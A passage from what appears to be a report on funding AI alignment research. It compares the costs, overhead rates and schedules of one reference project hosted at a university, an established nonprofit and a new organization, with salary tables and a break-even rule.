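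Haste can also slow a project down. Apollo tried its new interpretability method on large models before it was confident the method worked on small ones, and regarded this as a mistake. A separate project set out to show, end to end, how training could make a model deceptive, but the team eventually narrowed it to a small part of that question.

Resolution doesn't accept that it has to choose between urgent work and longer projects. Much of its planned research is theoretical, and it criticizes AI companies' safety teams for pursuing too few research directions, most of them purely experimental. It hopes automation will make deep work faster but isn't confident this will happen in time. It also worries that urgent work could crowd out its longer projects.

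Much of the disagreement is about whether an early result can indicate a long project's prospects, and sometimes it can. When Timaeus started, nobody knew whether the main quantities in its theory could be measured in neural networks of a useful size. Within four months it had evidence that they could, in simplified networks with up to 100 million parameters. This didn't make any AI system safer, but it gave a funder a reason to continue. Applicants proposing a long project could name a similar test and the month they expect to finish it.

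The host institution affects how long a team can go without a first result. A tenured professor keeps a salary through several years without one. A new organization with a one-year grant may have to apply for its next grant by month eight or nine, because funders take time to decide, and it needs something to show by then. If hiring takes the first six months, only two or three are left for research, which gives the team a strong incentive to pick a small question. A funder who wants deep work from a new organization can remove much of that pressure by paying for two years at the start.

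## The same project costed and scheduled in three places

For simplicity, this comparison first assumes that every host pays its researchers the same. The reference project would then cost a funder about $1,230,000 at a nonprofit or a new organization. At a university, it would cost $1,100,000 with overhead limited to 10%, or $1,550,000 with overhead at 55%. Actual salaries differ between hosts, which changes this ranking.

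The university columns below use Coefficient Giving's limit and the 55% example rate. For the nonprofit, administration is 18% of direct costs, close to FAR.AI's rate in 2024. That rate included almost no rent, so desks are listed separately at $14,500 each. The new organization hires one operations employee for $120,000 and spends $50,000 on lawyers, insurance, recruiting and other set-up costs.

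Each schedule starts on the day a funder commits the money and includes time for recruiting. The university takes a month to sign the contract and five to find postdoctoral researchers. The nonprofit takes a month to sign the contract and four to hire. The new organization takes nine months to get started, an estimate based on Formation Research's experience. Each team then spends four months on experiments and one on writing.

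| | University, 10% overhead | University, 55% overhead | Established nonprofit | New organization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | $600,000 | $600,000 | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Rented computing | $250,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Other direct costs | $150,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Overhead or administration | $100,000 | $550,000 | $180,000 (assumed) | $120,000 (assumed) |
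| Four desks | In overhead | In overhead | $58,000 (assumed) | $58,000 (assumed) |
| Set-up | $0 | $0 | $0 | $50,000 (assumed) |
| Total | $1,100,000 | $1,550,000 | $1,238,000 | $1,228,000 |
| Months until research starts (assumed) | 6 | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| Months to first result (assumed) | 11 | 11 | 10 | 14 |

The $10,000 difference between the nonprofit and the new organization is much smaller than the likely error in the assumptions, so the two are tied on cost.

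### What the researchers cost

The $600,000 staff budget covers four people at $150,000 each. A university would probably spend far less on four people, and some nonprofits would spend far more.

A doctoral student who works half-time as a researcher at the University of California earns $3,174 to $4,480 a month from fall 2026, according to the union UAW 4811's *ASE Salary Scales*. On the fourth of the pay scale's six steps, that is $46,656 a year. UCLA adds 3.5% of pay for benefits, and tuition, fees and health insurance come to $23,682 at UC Irvine (2025). The total is about $72,000 a year.

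Students from outside California can cost another $15,102 in tuition. The University of California's *Understanding Graduate Student Employee Total Compensation* (2026) puts the package for one such researcher with a family at $102,943, including child care and health insurance for dependents.

A postdoctoral researcher with two years' experience must earn at least $76,881 from October 2026, according to UCSF's *Pay and Benefits*. Adding benefits at UCLA's rate of 20.3% brings the cost to about $92,500. Stanford University's minimum is higher, starting at $79,056. A professor competing with AI companies for a good engineer may have to pay well above either minimum. Costs are lower at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where the School of Engineering's *Proposal Budget Resources* (2026) budgets $50,588 for a doctoral student and $71,233 for a postdoctoral researcher.

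Alignment nonprofits compete more directly with AI companies for staff. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, a March 2026 advertisement, lists a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000, and its *Member of Technical Staff*, also from 2026, lists $286,000 to $503,000. METR's *Careers* adds insurance, catered meals and matching retirement contributions of up to 8% of salary. Research scientists elsewhere in the field may earn $120,000 to $190,000. The midpoint of that range, $155,000, comes to $186,000 with an assumed 20% for benefits and payroll taxes.

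The next table compares a university team of two doctoral students and two postdoctoral researchers with four nonprofit scientists at $186,000 each. Computing and other costs stay at $400,000. The last column shows how many people a total grant of $1,200,000 would support after those costs and administration.

| Host | Staff cost for four people | Whole project with four people | People on a $1,200,000 grant |
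|---|---|---|---|
| University, 10% overhead | $329,000 | $802,000 | 8.4 |
| University, 55% overhead | $329,000 | $1,115,000 | 4.7 |
| Established nonprofit | $744,000 | $1,408,000 | 3.1 |
| New organization | $744,000 | $1,372,000 | 3.1 |

With four people on the project in each place, even the university that charges 55% overhead costs about $257,000 less than the new organization. Four scientists paid at the bottom of METR's higher salary range would cost about $1,373,000 with benefits, which is more than all the direct costs of the reference project.

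Four people at one host may not do as much work as four at another. On a $1,200,000 grant, each nonprofit scientist would have to do about 1.5 times as much as a member of the university team to make up for the nonprofit's smaller headcount if the university charges 55% overhead, and 2.7 times as much if it charges 10%. A ratio of 1.5 seems quite plausible for experienced researchers. Doctoral students take courses, and the University of California limits their paid work to 20 hours a week. Counting only those hours, a student costs $144,000 per full-time year, much more than a postdoctoral researcher. But students whose thesis is on the project usually work many more hours, and the university often pays most of their supervising professor's salary.

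The university's advantage also depends on hiring trainees. UCLA's benefit rate for other academic staff is 43.3%, so a research engineer with a $150,000 salary would cost $215,000, or $29,000 more than the nonprofit scientist. A university may offer no savings on pay for a project that needs four experienced engineers.

A low overhead rate can also raise direct costs. Stanford University's *Stanford will cover more tuition costs for research assistants* (2026) explains that from 2026–27, a grant with full overhead pays 25% of a research assistant's tuition, while other grants pay 60%. Full-overhead grants previously paid 45%, so the change saves them about $8,500 per student over three academic quarters. This implies that full tuition is about $42,500, and that a grant with limited overhead pays almost $15,000 more per student than one with full overhead. For two students, the extra $30,000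 offsets only a small part of the saving on overhead. The policy doesn't cover Stanford's medical school. MIT's *Research Assistant Tuition Subsidy FAQ* (2026) says that professors receive the same 55% subsidy on all sponsored funds, so a low overhead rate doesn't raise tuition costs there.

A fixed grant that lasts several years has to cover pay rises. University of California's *2026-27 Salary Scales for Represented Academic Appointees* (2026) raised the postdoctoral scale by 3.5% in October, and Stanford suggests budgeting for rises of 4.5% a year. At Stanford's rate, a postdoctoral researcher costs 9% more in the third year than in the first.

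### The break-even rule

Leaving pay aside, a new organization is cheaper to administer than a university when:

set-up cost + (yearly operations cost × years) < overhead rate × yearly base × years

A new organization would spend $170,000 in its first year, with $50,000 going to set-up and $120,000 to operations. That is more than the $100,000 a university would receive in overhead at a 10% rate and far less than the $550,000 it would receive at 55%. Counting desks as part of operations raises the new organization's total to $228,000, which is still between the two university figures.

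Dividing $228,000 by the $1,000,000 base gives a break-even rate of 22.8%. A longer project spreads the set-up cost over more years, so the rate falls to 19.5% over three years, but it cannot fall below 17.8% because the organization pays for operations and desks every year. A project of this size therefore cannot get its break-even rate below a 10% limit, however long it runs. To do that, it would need a base of more than $1,780,000 a year, without adding desks or a second operations hire.

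The new organization would spend much less on administration than a university with a high negotiated rate. Berkeley charges 60.5% for research, according to *Contracts & Grants*, a page from Lawrence Hall of Science, the university's science museum. On the reference project that is $605,000, or $377,000 more than the new organization would spend.

A new organization's savings on administration may not cover its higher pay. In the four-person comparison, it spends about $158,000 less on administration than the university with 55% overhead, but $415,000 more on staff.

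### The cost of a month of research

Suppose a funder cares about what a team can do in the 24 months after the funding decision. A new organization that needs nine months to start has 15 months left for research. If its founders already have a team, it might start after three months and have 21.

Waiting uses up very little of a university grant, because the university charges overhead only on what the team spends. But a new organization pays some people before the research begins. The figures below assume that it employs an operations person for all 24 months and one founder from the first day, and that the other researchers arrive when the research starts.

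If the new organization took nine months to start and pay were equal across hosts, it would spend $1,250,000 on direct costs during the research, $72,500 on desks, $50,000 on set-up, $240,000 on operations and $112,500 on the founder's first nine months. The total is $1,725,000 for 15 months of research, or $115,000 a month. The last column shows the same calculation with each host's own pay.

| Host | Months of research in 24 | Cost per research month, equal pay | Cost per research month, each host's pay |
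|---|---|---|---|
| University, 10% overhead | 18 | $91,700 | $66,800 |
| University, 55% overhead | 18 | $129,200 | $92,900 |
| Established nonprofit | 19 | $103,200 | $117,300 |
| New organization, recruiting a team | 15 | $115,000 | $128,800 |
| New organization, team in place | 21 | $103,800 | $116,200 |

The nonprofit and the new organization are no longer tied when time is included. A founder who still has to recruit pays almost $12,000 more per month of research than the nonprofit does. A founder who already has a team pays about the same as the nonprofit and gets two more months.

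### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row below changes one input to the reference project and keeps the rest the same. Figures are in thousands of dollars for one year.

| Change | University, 10% | University, 55% | Nonprofit | New organization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,100 | 1,550 | 1,238 | 1,228 |
| Two people instead of four | 770 | 1,085 | 855 | 899 |
| Eight people | 1,760 | 2,480 | 2,004 | 1,886 |
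| Chip prices double | 1,375 | 1,938 | 1,533 | 1,478 |
| Chip prices halve | 963 | 1,356 | 1,091 | 1,103 |
| Free computing at the university only | 825 | 1,163 | 1,238 | 1,228 |
| Each host's own pay | 802 | 1,115 | 1,408 | 1,372 |
| Operations employee costs $252,000 | 1,100 | 1,550 | 1,238 | 1,360 |

The university with a 10% limit is cheapest in every row. The other three hosts change places fairly easily.

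Free computing moves the university with 55% overhead from last place to second, because it saves $250,000 in computing and the $137,500 of overhead charged on that amount. The advantage is smaller if the free computing is on a national machine, which nonprofits can use too. Using each host's own salaries changes the order in much the same way.

Chip prices have little effect on how the three hosts rank by cost, because every host pays them. Doubling either the price or the number of GPU-hours raises every total but leaves the ranking unchanged. Halving the price changes the ranking only by making the nonprofit slightly cheaper than the new organization.

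Team size mainly affects the choice between the nonprofit and the new organization. The new organization costs $44,000 more with two researchers but $118,000 less with eight, if one operations employee can still do all the work.

The $120,000 for that employee may be too low. METR's *Head of People*, an older advertisement for someone to run hiring and personnel, offered $275,000 to $315,000, or roughly $180,000 to $240,000 for a less senior candidate. A $210,000 salary plus 20% for benefits costs $252,000, which would make the new organization $122,000 more expensive than the nonprofit. A founder could pay less by hiring outside Berkeley or part-time, but should price the job before assuming the two organizations cost about the same.

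If the overhead limit rose to 15%, the university would cost $1,150,000 and still be the cheapest. Above 22.8% the new organization would be cheaper than the university, and above 23.8% the nonprofit would be too. The Alignment Project's 20% option would pay $120,000 on this project. If the grant covered neither desks nor set-up, the nonprofit would be $118,000 short and the new organization $108,000 short.

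Having a team ready changes the schedule more than the choice of host does. A university or nonprofit with available researchers could start after the one-month contract and have a first result in month 6. A new organization with a team in place would have one in month 8, which is earlier than a university or nonprofit that still has to hire.

### A theory project and a compute-heavy project

The three places rank differently for two projects with unusual budgets. The theory project employs two people for a year at $150,000 each, spends $50,000 on travel and other costs, and needs no computing. The compute-heavy project has the same staffing, $100,000 of other costs and $2,000,000 of rented computing, which would keep about 76 H100s running all year at $3 per GPU-hour.

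| Project | University, 10% | University, 55% | Nonprofit | New organization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | $385,000 | $542,500 | $442,000 | $549,000 |
| Compute-heavy | $2,640,000 | $3,720,000 | $2,861,000 | $2,599,000 |

For the theory project, the new organization is the most expensive host, even compared with a university that charges 55% overhead. Set-up, operations and desks add $199,000 to the $350,000 cost of the research. Two theorists who want independence would do better with a fiscal sponsor. If the sponsor took 10% of the whole grant and they rented two desks, the project would cost about $421,000. Hiring two postdoctoral researchers at a university at the California rate would reduce the cost to about $258,000 with the 10% limit on overhead.

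The compute-heavy project is the only case here in which the new organization costs less than a university with overhead limited to 10%. The university may charge $200,000 of overhead on the computing alone. The new organization's $199,000 covers all of its administration and set-up, and it doesn't need more administrative staff to rent more chips.

The nonprofit's figure is probably too high for the same reason. If it applied its 18% overhead only to the staff and other costs, its total would be $2,501,000, the lowest of all. A funder of a project like this should ask either a nonprofit or a university to leave computing out of the overhead calculation. At a university's 55% rate, this would save $1,100,000.

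A new organization may not be able to use its $41,000 cost advantage over the university. A supplier that wants 25% in advance would ask for $500,000 before the first experiment, and the saving would disappear if the organization paid 2.1% more for its chips.

### Mistakes that change the ranking

Confusing a rate on direct costs with a share of the total budget can reverse a close comparison. The new organization spends $228,000 on administration, desks and set-up, while a university with a 20% overhead rate would charge $200,000 on the same direct costs. But a founder could truthfully say that the $228,000 is 18.6% of the new organization's $1,228,000 budget, which sounds cheaper than the university's 20%.

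Donated space and chips also make budgets hard to compare. A university proposal without a computing budget may depend on a campus cluster that would cost $250,000 to replace, and a new nonprofit may be using a friend's office. If the donation is certain, the funder does pay less. But to compare hosts, a funder should include the market price of space and computing in every budget, because the cluster may be full next year and the friend may want the office back.

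Charging a new organization's entire set-up cost to its first project is also misleading when the organization expects to run others. Spread over three years, $50,000 is about $16,700 a year, but this assumes that the organization lasts three years. If it has an even chance of closing after the first year and otherwise lasts all three, its expected life is two years and the fair charge is $25,000 a year. Founders will tend to budget using the lower figure.

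It is easy to compare an existing team with a hypothetical one without noticing. A nonprofit with researchers free to start would have a first result in month 6, and a founder who still has to recruit would have one in month 14. The gap would shrink from eight months to four if both had to recruit, and to two if both already had a team, so only part of it comes from the host.
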